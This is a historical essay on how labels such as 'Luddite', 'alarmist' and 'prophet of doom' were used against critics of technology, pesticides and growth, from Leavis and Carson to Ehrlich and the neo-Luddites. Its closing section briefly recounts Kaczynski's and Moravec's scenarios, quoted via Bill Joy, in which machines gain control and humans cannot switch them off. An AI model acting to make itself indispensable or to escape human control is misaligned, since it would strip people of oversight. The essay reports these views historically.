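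The literary critic F. R. Leavis replied in 1962 with a lecture that Prospect's *Two Cultures?* describes as "lavishly" ad hominem. He also argued, according to The Spectator (1962), that Dickens, Ruskin and Lawrence had profoundly understood the social consequences of industry, and that Ruskin could never have reduced well-being to a material standard of living. This challenged Snow's assumption that food, health and schooling determine whether a change was good.

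Critics lampooned Leavis as a "Luddite". In his 1966 lecture *Luddites?*, reprinted in Collini (2013), he complained that nobody would address his argument, and that critics attached a different view to his name and made it the target of "a routine play of contemptuous and dismissing reference". His complaint was probably justified, though he had given his critics an easy excuse to dismiss him by spending a whole earlier lecture abusing Snow.

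### Who counted as a "Luddite" by 1986

In 1986 Donnelly collected examples of the word from about a dozen years of newspapers, magazines and books. Some fitted quite well. *Time* gave the name "Washington Luddites" to American printers who had damaged presses in a dispute over new photographic printing technology. In 1986 a British official called Fleet Street, the centre of the national newspaper trade, "one of the great bastions of Luddism" because its printers were resisting computers. The historian Emma Griffin told the BBC that the Wapping dispute that year, when print unions picketed Rupert Murdoch's new computerised plant, is an accurate modern parallel. The Luddites had feared for their wages, she said, and the printers feared that computers would make them obsolete. The official presumably did not mean that the printers' worry about pay was reasonable.

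The label fit Arthur Scargill, who led the British miners' strike of 1984, much less well. An editorial in Toronto's *Globe and Mail* called him a "Pithead Luddite" and accused him of "economic vandalism" for sending strikers to picket away from their own collieries. But the miners were striking against pit closures, which they expected to cost some 20,000 jobs, and not against a machine. Anyone defending the closures needed to show that the pits were losing money and would go on losing it, and calling Scargill a Luddite did not show that.

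In December 1983 the American science magazine *Discover* labelled opponents of genetic engineering "the new Luddites", complaining that they used "legal action or the threat of it" to hold up research. Donnelly thought this contradicted even the popular idea of Luddites as violent protesters. Unlike the masked men at Linthwaite, a plaintiff also has to state an objection, which the other side answers in front of a judge.

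People who sympathised with workers used the word in the same way. A Canadian member of parliament from the left-wing New Democratic Party wanted employees to have a say in new technology to stop them "turning into Luddites". A development charity's pamphlet extended the word beyond technology and called fear of imports from poor countries the modern equivalent of Luddism. Others applied the word to themselves or denied that it fit them. The literary scholar Northrop Frye confessed that he was "still a Luddite in regard to computers", while a publishing executive who objected to illegal photocopying insisted that his side was "not trying to be luddite at all".

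Donnelly concluded that "Luddite" had become "a non-specific term of opprobrium", used in debate to mark out a position or discredit an opponent. He found that the people using it all stressed hostility to technology or progress but had no precise definition beyond that. His examples show how loosely the word could be used, but not how often this happened, because he chose them to illustrate his point and did not count uses. He wanted labour historians to keep the word for the events of 1811 to 1817, because he thought that applying it to machine-breaking in general would also bring in the popular contempt attached to it.

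At least one writer of the period, the philosopher Lyons (1979), defined his terms. *Are Luddites Confused?* set out a version of "luddism" that he thought deserved serious debate. On this view, "know-how", or skill at reaching narrow and well-defined goals, advances quickly, while "know-whether", the wisdom to foresee all the consequences and judge whether they are good, shows no noticeable progress. If so, new powers will tend to grow faster than people's ability to use them well, which is a general reason to be wary of technical advances even before looking at any particular one. This position is much broader than the Luddites' own, and the modern label fairly describes someone who holds it. An opponent could dispute it by arguing that societies do learn to manage dangerous inventions.

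### A charge that critics learned to avoid

Donnelly borrowed part of his account from David Noble, a historian of technology who wrote from a Marxist perspective and defended machine-breaking. Noble had written that "Luddite" became "a convenient device for disparaging and isolating the occasional opponent to progress", and a charge that thoughtful people did everything they could to avoid.

Noble (1995), in *Progress without People*, which reprints articles from 1983, traces this to the spread of a belief in technological progress. In his view the Luddites did not reject progress, because nobody had yet taught them to believe in it. Over the following decades, economists, industrialists and scientists came to describe progress as inevitable and good. Many socialists agreed, because they expected the same machines to free workers once workers owned them. After that, anyone who wanted a hearing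 first had to declare faith in progress. A union official who did so found it hard to oppose any particular machine, and one who refused lost his credibility before he had said what was wrong with it. MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) describes the same habit a decade later, when people still said "I'm no Luddite, but" before even "the most tepid criticism" of a technology.

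Noble claimed that people had never debated the Luddites' strategy "and found [it] lacking", but had condemned it as "dangerous and demented". This may be true of machine-breaking as a tactic, but Noble's own evidence shows that economists did debate whether machinery harmed workers. In 1821 David Ricardo, the leading economist in Britain, wrote that the workers' belief that it often did was "not founded on prejudice and error". Other economists attacked him for encouraging the workers, but he didn't change his view. He still opposed restricting machines, because he thought capital would then move to competitors abroad who used them, leaving even less work in England. Noble answered that by the 1990s companies were installing the machines and then moving abroad anyway. Both men gave reasons for their positions, though Noble also used dismissive names for his opponents, among them "apologists"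 and "techno-zealots".

The novelist Pynchon (1984), in *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?*, discussed the word on the 25th anniversary of Snow's lecture. He called Snow's use of it "clearly polemical", because it implied an irrational fear and hatred of science. He also noted that the word was a handy way to call opponents "both politically reactionary and anti-capitalist at the same time". Those two accusations are usually made against different people. Pynchon found it hard to see Ned Ludd as a "technophobic crazy", because the stocking frame was already old. He supposed that people resented the machines because a few owners were accumulating them and each one could do the work of several people.

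Pynchon wrote that by 1984 the word was "applied with contempt to anyone with doubts about technology, especially the nuclear kind". He used the word loosely himself, though openly and with affection, calling King Kong a "classic Luddite saint" and President Eisenhower an unintentional Luddite for warning about the power of generals and corporations. He doubted that computers would meet the same hostility as knitting frames, since writers were "stampeding to buy word processors". He predicted that the next great challenge would come when artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converged.

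### The "Luddite fallacy"

Economists gave the name "Luddite fallacy" to the belief that labour-saving machines must cause lasting unemployment across the economy. Economics Help's *The Luddite Fallacy* reports that almost all economists reject this belief, though they accept that a new technology may put people out of work temporarily. This use of the word at least identifies a specific error, and readers can follow the reasoning behind it with some arithmetic.

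Suppose a trade sells 1,000 pairs of stockings a week at £10 a pair, and each pair takes an hour to make. A new machine cuts that to half an hour. If labour is the only cost and competition forces employers to pass on the whole saving, the price falls to £5. The effect on jobs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With a constant elasticity *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e*. Since each pair needs half the labour, total hours of work change by a factor of 2^*e* ÷ 2.

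| | Pairs sold | Hours worked | Customers spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 1,000 | 1,000 | £10,000 |
| After, elasticity 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | £20,000 |
| After, elasticity 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | £10,000 |
| After, elasticity 0.5 | 1,414 | 707 | £7,071 |

So the same machine can double the work in a trade or cut it by 29%. People who own few stockings may buy many more when the price falls, but once they have plenty, a further price drop mostly saves them money.

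In the last row, that saving is £2,929 a week. If customers spend it on other things that also take an hour of labour for every £10, it pays for 293 hours of work elsewhere. Added to the 707 hours left in the stocking trade, this makes 1,000, the same as before. The name refers to the mistake of counting the 293 hours lost in the stocking trade and missing the 293 gained elsewhere. The same reasoning also reduces the apparent gain in work from an elasticity of 2. If the extra £10,000 that customers spend on stockings comes from other trades, those trades lose 1,000 hours.

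The sum balances neatly because of its assumptions. If the machine's owner has no competitors and keeps the price at £10, sales stay at 1,000 pairs, hours fall to 500, and any new work depends on what the owner does with the extra profit. If the other goods need only one hour of labour per £20, customers' £2,929 pays for about 146 hours, and total work also falls by about 146 hours. In practice wages, working hours and investment would adjust too, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that the offsetting jobs depend on customers having something else to buy that still needs human labour.

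Even when the total balances, some people gain and others lose. Everybody who buys stockings gains a little, while the knitters who supplied those 293 hours lose their living. The new work may be in another town, need a skill they don't have, or come too late for a worker who is already fifty. The economist Kenneth Rogoff wrote in *King Ludd is Still Dead* (Project Syndicate, 2012) that people had by and large found other jobs, as economists predicted, though possibly after "a long period of painful adjustment".

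The Cato Institute's *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, a free-market paper from the 1980s, disputes fears about jobs without using the label. It says conservative economic thinkers tended to call worried people "Luddites" and judges the term "both unfair and inaccurate". The term could not fairly describe Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics who was concerned about how technology would affect different income groups. The paper argues that lasting reductions in work have historically taken the form of shorter days and weeks. It attributes temporary unemployment mainly to workers who had earned more than a competitive market would pay and held out for similar wages after losing their jobs. This account is harsh on the unemployed, and the croppers would have rejected it, but an economist could check it by comparing what displaced workers earned before with the jobs they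 turned down.

The historical record supports the economists, with some reservations. John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in the 1930s and called the problem "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". American economists debated it in that decade and again in the 1960s. According to the economic historian Gregory Woirol, neither debate reached a firm conclusion, and both faded when a war brought unemployment down. But large federal studies in both periods found that lasting technological unemployment was not occurring.

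AI has renewed the debate over whether automation will keep creating new jobs. Rogoff had already asked how much longer the old pattern would hold, and in 2014 Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, said he no longer believed that automation would always create new jobs. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to disrupt the labour market without necessarily causing mass unemployment, because people will still be needed for some tasks and will work with AI on others. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI and robots will eventually be able to do every task. If Hinton is right, customers could spend the money they save on other things without creating much work for people.

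David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, called the idea that AI will destroy jobs "a Luddite idea that is being disproven every single day" in a podcast remark quoted in NPR's *Get with the times* (2026). Employment figures can show that AI has not destroyed many jobs so far, but they can't disprove a forecast about machines that nobody has built yet.

The word "fallacy" fairly describes the inference that a machine that reduces the work in one trade must permanently reduce the work in all of them. It is unfair to a worker who says a machine will eliminate her job, because she may be right, as the croppers were. It is also unfair to an economist who gives a reason why new jobs may not appear this time. Two centuries of recovery are good grounds for doubting that economist, but throughout that period machines always left people plenty of other work to do.

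## 1962 to 1990: alarmist and prophet of doom in disputes over pesticides and growth

People use "Luddite" to accuse someone of refusing a machine and "alarmist" to accuse someone of exaggerating a danger. From the 1960s, opponents used "alarmist", "hysterical" and "prophet of doom" to dismiss two well-known sets of warnings, one about pesticides and the other about population and economic growth. The main warnings about pesticides were sound, but the most specific forecasts about population were badly wrong.

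### The sect of Alarmists

The first people called alarmists were British politicians who feared the French Revolution. The noun dates from 1792, according to Merriam-Webster's *alarmist*. In February 1793, weeks after the execution of Louis XVI, 21 members of parliament met in Pall Mall and resolved to break with Charles James Fox, the Whig leader, who still sympathised with the Revolution. Their reluctant leader, William Windham, complained that he had become "a sort of head of a party", which people had nicknamed "the sect of Alarmists" (Orchin 2025, *‘The sect of Alarmists’*).

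In the entry for *Alarmists* in his satirical *Political Dictionary*, Charles Pigott calls them "miserable politicians, who have been dupes of the sound" and says they were bewildered by "fears for themselves". He thus attributes their opinion to their character. But Windham had admired the Revolution until he visited Paris in 1791 and saw how the revolutionaries treated the king. He had evidence for his fear of events in France, though whether Britain was in similar danger was a separate question.

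The nickname did the group little harm. By early 1794 the group had grown to about 77 former Whigs, more than the 66 who stayed with Fox, and that July Windham joined the government as Secretary at War. The word soon lost its connection with the party. In 1849 the free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden used it in a general sense when he denounced "wicked alarmists and panic-mongers".

### Rachel Carson's case against spraying

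Rachel Carson was an American marine biologist, already famous for her books about the sea. *Silent Spring* (Carson, 1962) begins with a fable about a town where the birds vanish, livestock die and children fall ill after a white powder falls from the sky. Carson then told readers that the town did not exist. She said she knew of no community that had suffered all its misfortunes, though each had happened somewhere.

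Her argument was partly about chemistry. DDT and related insecticides, called chlorinated hydrocarbons, break down slowly and collect in fat, so they can become more concentrated as they pass along a food chain. If a cow ate hay containing 7 to 8 parts per million of DDT, its milk would contain about 3 parts per million, but butter made from that milk could contain 65.

Carson also argued that heavy spraying defeated its own purpose. About a dozen insect species had evolved resistance to insecticides before 1945, and 137 had by 1960. Spraying also killed the predators that kept pests down. After a campaign against the Japanese beetle in Illinois, treated cornfields had almost twice as many corn borers as untreated ones, and the borer was by far the costlier pest.

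Carson wrote, "It is not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used." She objected that people who knew little about these poisons had spread them widely, after little research and often without the knowledge of those exposed. As an alternative, she described apple growers in Nova Scotia who sprayed lightly and at carefully chosen times. They harvested as much good fruit as growers who sprayed heavily, and spent only 10 to 20% as much on insecticides as growers in most other areas.

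Some of Carson's passages invited the charge of exaggeration. She asked whether anyone could believe that the earth could take such a "barrage of poisons" without becoming "unfit for all life", and ranked chemical contamination beside nuclear war as the central problem of the age. She also used labels of her own, accusing pest-control specialists of "fanatic zeal", and attributed some entomologists' support for chemicals to research funding from chemical companies. Bentham had found the same sort of motive behind the cry of "No innovation!" Like him, she mostly gave her evidence before she criticized her opponents.

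### Names and answers

The attacks began before Carson's book was published, because the *New Yorker* had printed parts of it that summer. In July, Chemical Week's *Nature Is for the Birds* (1962) put opponents of pesticides in one "motley lot" with organic farmers, antivivisectionists and people who rejected blood transfusions. The magazine conceded that some of them were educated or fairly reasonable, but claimed they all shared the fallacy that whatever is natural is good. Carson's evidence about resistant insects did not depend on that belief, and it mattered even to farmers who cared nothing for nature, because their sprays might stop working.

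In *Silence, Miss Carson*, the biochemist Darby (1962) reviewed Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* for a chemists' magazine. *How to make a villain*, by the historian David Hecht, quotes his suggestion that the book's philosophy might help bring "the end of all human progress". Other critics focused on Carson's sex, including one reviewer who said the book reminded him of trying to win an argument with a woman.

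Environment & Society Portal's *The Personal Attacks on Rachel Carson as a Woman Scientist* gives more examples. Ezra Taft Benson, a former Secretary of Agriculture, wrote privately to former President Eisenhower that Carson was "probably a communist", and wondered why a "spinster was so worried about genetics". In a letter to the *New Yorker*, another critic also accused her of communist sympathies, and added that it was just like a woman to be scared of "a few little bugs".

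Carson answered her critics in a speech after publication, saying that one obvious way to weaken a cause was "to discredit the person who champions it". She listed some of the names she had been called, including "bird lover" and "priestess of nature". She also quoted a newspaper report from Pennsylvania that nobody at two county farm offices had read the book, but "all disapproved of it heartily".

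The pesticide industry also made alarming predictions. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*, the chemical company Monsanto parodied the opening fable of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in "The Desolate Year", which described a world starving without pesticides. Robert White-Stevens, a chemist at American Cyanamid, said on television that if people followed Carson's teachings, "we would return to the Dark Ages". Both were arguing against giving up pesticides entirely, which Carson had explicitly said she was not proposing.

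A few replies did address the evidence. Time's review, *Pesticides*, called Carson's book an "emotional and inaccurate outburst" and "hysterically overemphatic". But it also quoted claims that were too sweeping to be true, such as her statement that nobody could add pesticides to water anywhere without threatening the purity of water everywhere. The review cited figures too, including a government study's estimate that cotton yields would fall by 40% without pesticides.

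The best evidence in Time's review was an experiment by Wayland Hayes of the US Public Health Service, who fed 51 convict volunteers 200 times the normal amount of DDT. The DDT built up in their bodies for about a year, and then they excreted it as fast as they took it in. Doctors found them as healthy as a control group. The experiment was a good test for common effects that appeared quickly, but it could easily miss rare or slow ones. If DDT had harmed one person in a hundred at that dose, there would have been a 60% chance (0.99^51) that none of the 51 would be affected. A cancer that took twenty years to appear would also have escaped notice.

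When *Time*'s reviewer described accidental poisonings as very rare, Carson replied that California alone recorded 900 to 1,000 poisonings from farm chemicals a year. An exchange like this might have settled a question of fact, because each side had said what it was counting.

I. L. Baldwin, an agricultural bacteriologist, wrote a milder review in *Science*. Hecht notes that Baldwin agreed pesticides needed "more careful and rigorous control" and could be a serious hazard, but wanted readers to weigh the hazard against the benefits to health and food production. Edwin Diamond, who had once worked with Carson, called her arguments "more emotional than accurate" in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1963 and asked why an industrialist would poison food that he ate himself. The magazine's *The Deafening Criticism of Silent Spring* (2017) found more "thinly-veiled sexism" than refutation in the piece.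 Diamond's question was at least an argument, but an easy answer was that the industrialist might not know the food was unsafe.

White-Stevens also said that robins had increased by nearly 1,200% in two decades, citing the Audubon Society's annual Christmas bird count. When the argument appeared in a scientific journal in 1964, scientists quickly refuted it. A volunteer count can rise simply because more volunteers take part, and a national winter total gives little information about which birds survive the spring in a sprayed town.

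### What the President's panel found

President Kennedy had asked his science advisers to investigate pesticides. The President's Science Advisory Committee's panel on the subject included several biologists, among them James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. *Use of Pesticides* (1963), the panel's report, conceded a good deal to each side.

They agreed with Carson's critics that the country had to keep using pesticides, which had raised harvests and controlled malaria and typhus. They found that residues in food sold across state lines rarely exceeded the legal limits, and that DDT had low toxicity to humans. They did not think these findings settled the question of long-term effects, which nobody had studied properly.

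On wildlife they agreed with Carson. Bird mortality had approached 80% in areas heavily treated against Dutch elm disease and some insect pests. In Wisconsin and Michigan, earthworms ate fallen leaves from sprayed elms, and robins ate the worms and died. At Clear Lake in California, the water contained 0.02 parts per million of an insecticide and the plankton contained 5 parts per million, a 250-fold increase in one step. The fish had hundreds or thousands of parts per million in their fat, and the grebes that ate the fish died. Some of these pesticide programmes had gone exactly as planned, so careless use could not explain all the deaths.

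The panel also found that officials had weaker evidence for their decisions on whether a pesticide was safe than on whether it worked. They had set legal limits for four common insecticides without ever finding a dose that had no effect on animals. The panel wanted an orderly reduction in the use of persistent pesticides, with elimination as the goal, though it suggested an exception for controlling insects that carry disease. Its members credited *Silent Spring* with making the public aware of the danger.

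"Alarmist" therefore fitted some of Carson's sentences but not her main argument. If anything, she was cautious about the amount of DDT in human fat, since she gave an average of 5.3 to 7.4 parts per million for people with no special exposure and the panel gave 12, counting breakdown products. But she went beyond the evidence when she suggested that such amounts might already be damaging people's livers. *Time* was right to challenge her on that point, though its readers would have been wrong to ignore the rest of her argument.

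### DDT and malaria

The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. Critics have since accused Carson of causing millions of deaths from malaria by turning the world against the chemical. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, blamed the suffering on "one person" who had "sounded a false alarm". In 2004 the journalist Tina Rosenberg, whom OUPblog quotes, wrote in the *New York Times* that *Silent Spring* was "now killing African children" because it still influenced public opinion.

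The timing and reach of the ban do not fit this accusation well. An American ban did not apply to African governments. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty in force since 2004, restricts DDT but still allows countries to use it against disease-carrying insects. Carson wrote that no responsible person would ignore insect-borne disease, and warned that resistance was already undermining the campaigns against it. According to the Environment & Society Portal, mosquitoes were becoming resistant in many places by the early 1970s because farmers had overused DDT, and the World Health Organization reluctantly gave up the insecticide for that reason. In Burkina Faso, where nearly 40% of people catch malaria each year, mosquitoes now resist the insecticides used against them, including DDT, according to Retro Report.

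A narrower version of the objection is stronger. DDT still works in some places, and its reputation may have made governments and donors reluctant to pay for it. South Africa replaced it with another insecticide in 1996. Mosquitoes that could survive the replacement spread, malaria cases rose sharply, and the country brought DDT back in 2000. Cases then fell, though new drugs helped. This is a reason to keep DDT for spraying houses where mosquitoes are still vulnerable to it. Carson had instead attacked the spraying of whole landscapes, which also made resistance more likely.

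### Famine in the 1970s

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes anyone began, and that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

These predictions were tied to a specific date, and they were wrong. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people during the decade, but the world's death rate fell. Ehrlich had also written that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would feed itself by 1971, if ever. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, as farmers planted high-yielding varieties developed by the agronomist Norman Borlaug.

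Borlaug himself predicted mass starvation if farmers had to do without DDT and other pesticides. American farmers lost DDT but kept most other pesticides, so his forecast was never tested.

Ehrlich had written that the famines would come in spite of any crash programme, which rules out the defence that his warning helped to prevent them by making governments take food and population seriously. If a programme averted them, he was wrong about what programmes could do. In 2009 he and his wife Anne, who had helped to write the book, argued that its most serious flaw was being too optimistic about the future. They also pointed out that he had explicitly said its imagined scenarios were not predictions. That is true, but the sentence about hundreds of millions of deaths was not in one of those scenarios.

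### What *The Limits to Growth* forecast

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) based its warning on a computer model, World3, that linked population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens built the model and wrote the book at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a group of businesspeople, scientists and officials. In the model, industry uses up the richest ores first. Mining the rest then takes more and more capital, which leaves less for factories and farms.

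In the run that assumed no major change in behavior, growth continued into the twenty-first century before industrial output and population fell. When the team doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse. They concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years. They also said that people could still choose a stable course, and ran the model with policies that achieved one. The book's forecast was conditional and covered the next century, so nothing that happened by 1990 could have refuted it.

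Many readers nevertheless remembered the book for predicting that metals would run out within decades. This was understandable, because it contained a table of how long known reserves would last. The table's copper figures show how the calculation worked.

| Assumption | Years that copper would last from about 1970 |
|---|---|
| Use stays the same | 36 |
| Use grows by 4.6% a year | 21 |
| Use grows by 4.6% a year, with five times the reserves | 48 |

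If reserves equal *s* years of present use, and use grows at a rate *r*, they last ln(1 + *rs*) ÷ *r* years. For copper, with *s* = 36 and *r* = 0.046, this gives 21 years. The team wanted to show that five times as much copper would last 180 years at a constant rate of use but only 48 with growth.

Quoting only the second row can make it look as though they expected copper to run out in the early 1990s. But the formula does have a weakness, because "reserves" means ore that companies have found and can mine profitably at current prices, so the figure grows when prices rise or mining improves. After two decades of heavy mining, known copper reserves were about as large as before.

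Christopher Freeman, one of a group of researchers at the University of Sussex, called The Limits to Growth "Malthus with a computer", after the English clergyman Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. But the Sussex group also answered the book's argument. They changed its computer model, World3, so that resource supplies and pollution control improved by a small percentage every year, and found that this could postpone the collapse indefinitely. The Meadows team objected that letting technology improve for ever at no cost assumed the very point in dispute, which was whether technical progress could keep pace with growth.

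John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, attacked warnings of catastrophe, including Carson's and Ehrlich's, in *The Doomsday Syndrome* (1972). He compared the new prophets of doom to the men who used to walk the streets with boards announcing the end of the world. By calling their belief a "syndrome", he presented it as a set of symptoms, an example of what Lewis called Bulverism. But Maddox also gave reasons, arguing that fear of distant catastrophe distracted people from problems they could solve. He thought food surpluses were more likely to be a problem in the 1970s and 1980s than famine. Poor harvests and soaring grain prices soon made that look complacent, but over the two decades he was much closer to the truth than Ehrlich.

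Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 that thirty years of data broadly followed World3's standard run. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios and found that two others fit more closely than the standard run. One assumed doubled resources and ended in collapse, while the other assumed rapid technical progress and led to a milder decline. The four were still close together at that point because they mostly diverge after about 2020. The comparisons therefore show that the model described several decades of growth reasonably well, but not yet whether it is right about the decline, which is the part that people called doom-mongering.

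### The bet on five metals

Julian Simon, an American economist, thought that people would solve shortages faster than they created them. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to look for more of it, use less, or find a substitute. In 1980 he published an article in *Science* subtitled "An Oversupply of False Bad News", and offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren.

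Ehrlich's side chose the metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and the period, from 29 September 1980 to 29 September 1990. They notionally bought $200 worth of each metal, or $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. The terms somewhat favored Ehrlich, who could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

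The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket had lost about 58% of its value, so Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990.

The result depended a good deal on the decade. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the inflation of the 1970s, and a deep recession soon reduced demand. In 1985 an international cartel that had propped up the price of tin collapsed. Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists later tested the same wager over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about three in five. Simon was therefore partly lucky, but Ehrlich's side had chosen the metals and the dates, and their stated reasons for expecting prices to rise were not about recessions or cartels.

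The bet was also a narrow test, because metals can be cheap even when people are hungry, rivers are polluted or bird species are dying out. In the 1990s Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused, saying that he would bet on human welfare but not on physical conditions that might not affect it. Both men disparaged each other, and Ehrlich had called Simon the leader of a "space-age cargo cult". That label was dismissive too, and like "prophet of doom" it was not evidence about future metal prices.

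### Similar names, different outcomes

By 1972, critics had called both Carson and Ehrlich prophets of doom, so readers could not tell from the label alone which of them to believe. The critics' credentials would not have helped much either. Darby, who had chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on food protection, was wrong about Carson's main argument, while Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, was largely right about Ehrlich's.

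The evidence behind Carson's and Ehrlich's warnings was a better guide to their accuracy than the labels were. Carson's strongest claims were about harm that had already happened. Anyone could go to a sprayed town and count dead robins, and the President's panel checked such reports within a year. Ehrlich's claim was about deaths in the next decade, and it depended on harvests failing to grow fast enough. A critic in 1968 could not yet count those deaths, but could have checked how new kinds of wheat were affecting yields in India.

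"Alarmist" became a fair word for Ehrlich's famine forecast once the 1970s had passed, because critics could quote the forecast and the date it gave. Calling *The Limits to Growth* alarmist needs a separate argument, because it made a different forecast over a much longer period.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Carson and Ehrlich are only two cases, and a writer could pick one to defend alarms in general or the other to mock them. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes a more systematic attempt to assess such alarms, by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. The 2001 edition had described warnings that governments ignored for too long, and the agency acknowledged that it had left out false alarms.

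Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged cases of a government regulating a danger that turned out not to exist. For each one, they asked whether a government had taken precautionary action and whether scientists now had good evidence that the risk was low. Irish Environment lists some of the names that critics gave such cases, including "environmental hoaxes" and "eco-myths".

The researchers accepted only four of the 88 cases as false alarms. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Regulators restricted the sweetener saccharin because it caused tumours in rats, but later research found that the process behind the tumours did not apply to humans. The other two were restrictions on treating food with radiation and measures against a second outbreak of a corn disease that had ruined part of the American harvest in 1970.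 The researchers put the remaining 84 cases in other groups, which included real risks, cases still in dispute, and cases that had never led to regulation.

A hostile article published by Cambridge Network objected that the definition relied on the researchers' own judgement of when there was "high confidence" that a risk was low, and that it counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it. The objection is serious, because under that rule a forecast of famine that led to no regulation could never count as a false alarm, however wrong it was. The writer also mentioned the agency's links with environmental groups and concluded that it was "clearly an organisation with a mission". Those links may be a reason to check the classification, but the objection to the definition would be just as strong without them.

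The result is also limited because the 88 cases came from accusations, not from a complete list of warnings. Critics of regulation presumably picked the examples they thought most embarrassing, which would tend to raise the share of false alarms. They may also have included weak examples for political reasons, which would lower it. Four in 88 is about 4.5%, but this is not the proportion of all warnings that prove false, so it is unsuitable as a base rate for a new one.

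PreventionWeb, summarising the report, took the result to support the view that precaution is "nearly always beneficial". That does not follow either, because a rule can address a real danger and still cost more than it saves. The review does give reason to check whether the danger was real when people call a past regulation a false alarm.

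## Since 1990: critics who call themselves Luddites, and a Luddite Award for AI warnings

In 1990 a few American critics of technology adopted "Luddite" as the name of a movement. Twenty-five years later a Washington think tank gave a Luddite Award to people who had warned about AI, including some who were working on it. Experiments suggest that adopting an insult can make the word less insulting but also somewhat harm the person who adopts it.

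### A movement takes the name

In March 1990 Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, published *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* in the magazine *Utne Reader*. Kirkpatrick Sale, another leading neo-Luddite, described it in *The Neo-Luddites* as an attempt to "give legitimacy" to people troubled by modern technology.

Glendinning set out three principles. The first is that neo-Luddites oppose technologies that destroy lives and communities, not technology in general. The second is that technologies are political, because people design them to serve particular interests. Television, for example, entertains a household but also gives companies a way to expand their markets and influence opinion. The third is that people who judge a machine only by its benefits to themselves will miss how it affects others. A writer who relies on her word processor may never think of the workers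 exposed to toxic chemicals in electronics factories.

Her programme went much further than her three principles. She wanted to dismantle nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and computer technologies, along with genetic engineering and television, and replace them with community-run solar, wind and water power and tools designed by their users. A reader could accept all three principles and still keep the computer, provided that somebody made the factories safer. An inspector could have measured the toxic exposure, but it is hard to see how anyone would test her description of television as a "centralized mind-controlling force". Glendinning (2012) recalled 1990 as a time when people were "far more given to bold language".

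The modern insult therefore fits her programme better than it fitted the knitters of 1811. Roszak, a sympathiser, makes a similar point in *In Defense of the Living Earth*. He thought the first Luddites would have settled for a living wage and some job security, and that neo-Luddites would be "sorely disappointed" in them.

In April 1996 the movement held a Second Luddite Congress at a Quaker meeting house in Barnesville, Ohio. Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress* points out that there had never been a first, though perhaps a thousand people met at Stockport on 15 April 1812 and planned to meet again. One delegate at Barnesville said, "I'm one of the enemy: I work for an engineering firm," but the others didn't see him that way. The congress's manifesto, quoted in Wikipedia's *Neo-Luddism*, described "a leaderless movement of passive resistance to consumerism" and to the frightening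 technologies of the computer age. Because the best-known opponent of technology in America that month was a murderer, the Unabomber, the delegates had good reason to stress that their resistance was passive.

### Bill Joy and the Unabomber

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. In September 1995 the *Washington Post* published his manifesto against industrial society. The FBI had shown the text to Sale, who called it "woodenly written" and "ill-argued", but wrote that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views", according to Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back*.

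After that, opponents could easily use guilt by association, which means rejecting a claim because a discredited person also believes it. If critics of technology often turned to violence, the police would have reason to watch them, but that would not show that the critics were wrong about technology.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, faced this problem. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) describes reading part of a forthcoming book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It quoted a passage by Kaczynski, whose name appeared only on the next page. The passage predicted that people would let intelligent machines make more and more decisions, because the machines' decisions would bring better results. Eventually society would be too complex for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". If a small elite kept control instead,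 it would no longer need anyone else's labour.

One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. He then wrote, "He is clearly a Luddite, but simply saying this does not dismiss his argument".

Joy showed the passage to friends and watched their reactions when they learned who had written it. He also found support for it in a book by Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist, who argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter and energy until humans could no longer afford to live. Anyone who took this argument seriously from Moravec had no good reason to ignore similar reasoning just because it came from Kaczynski.

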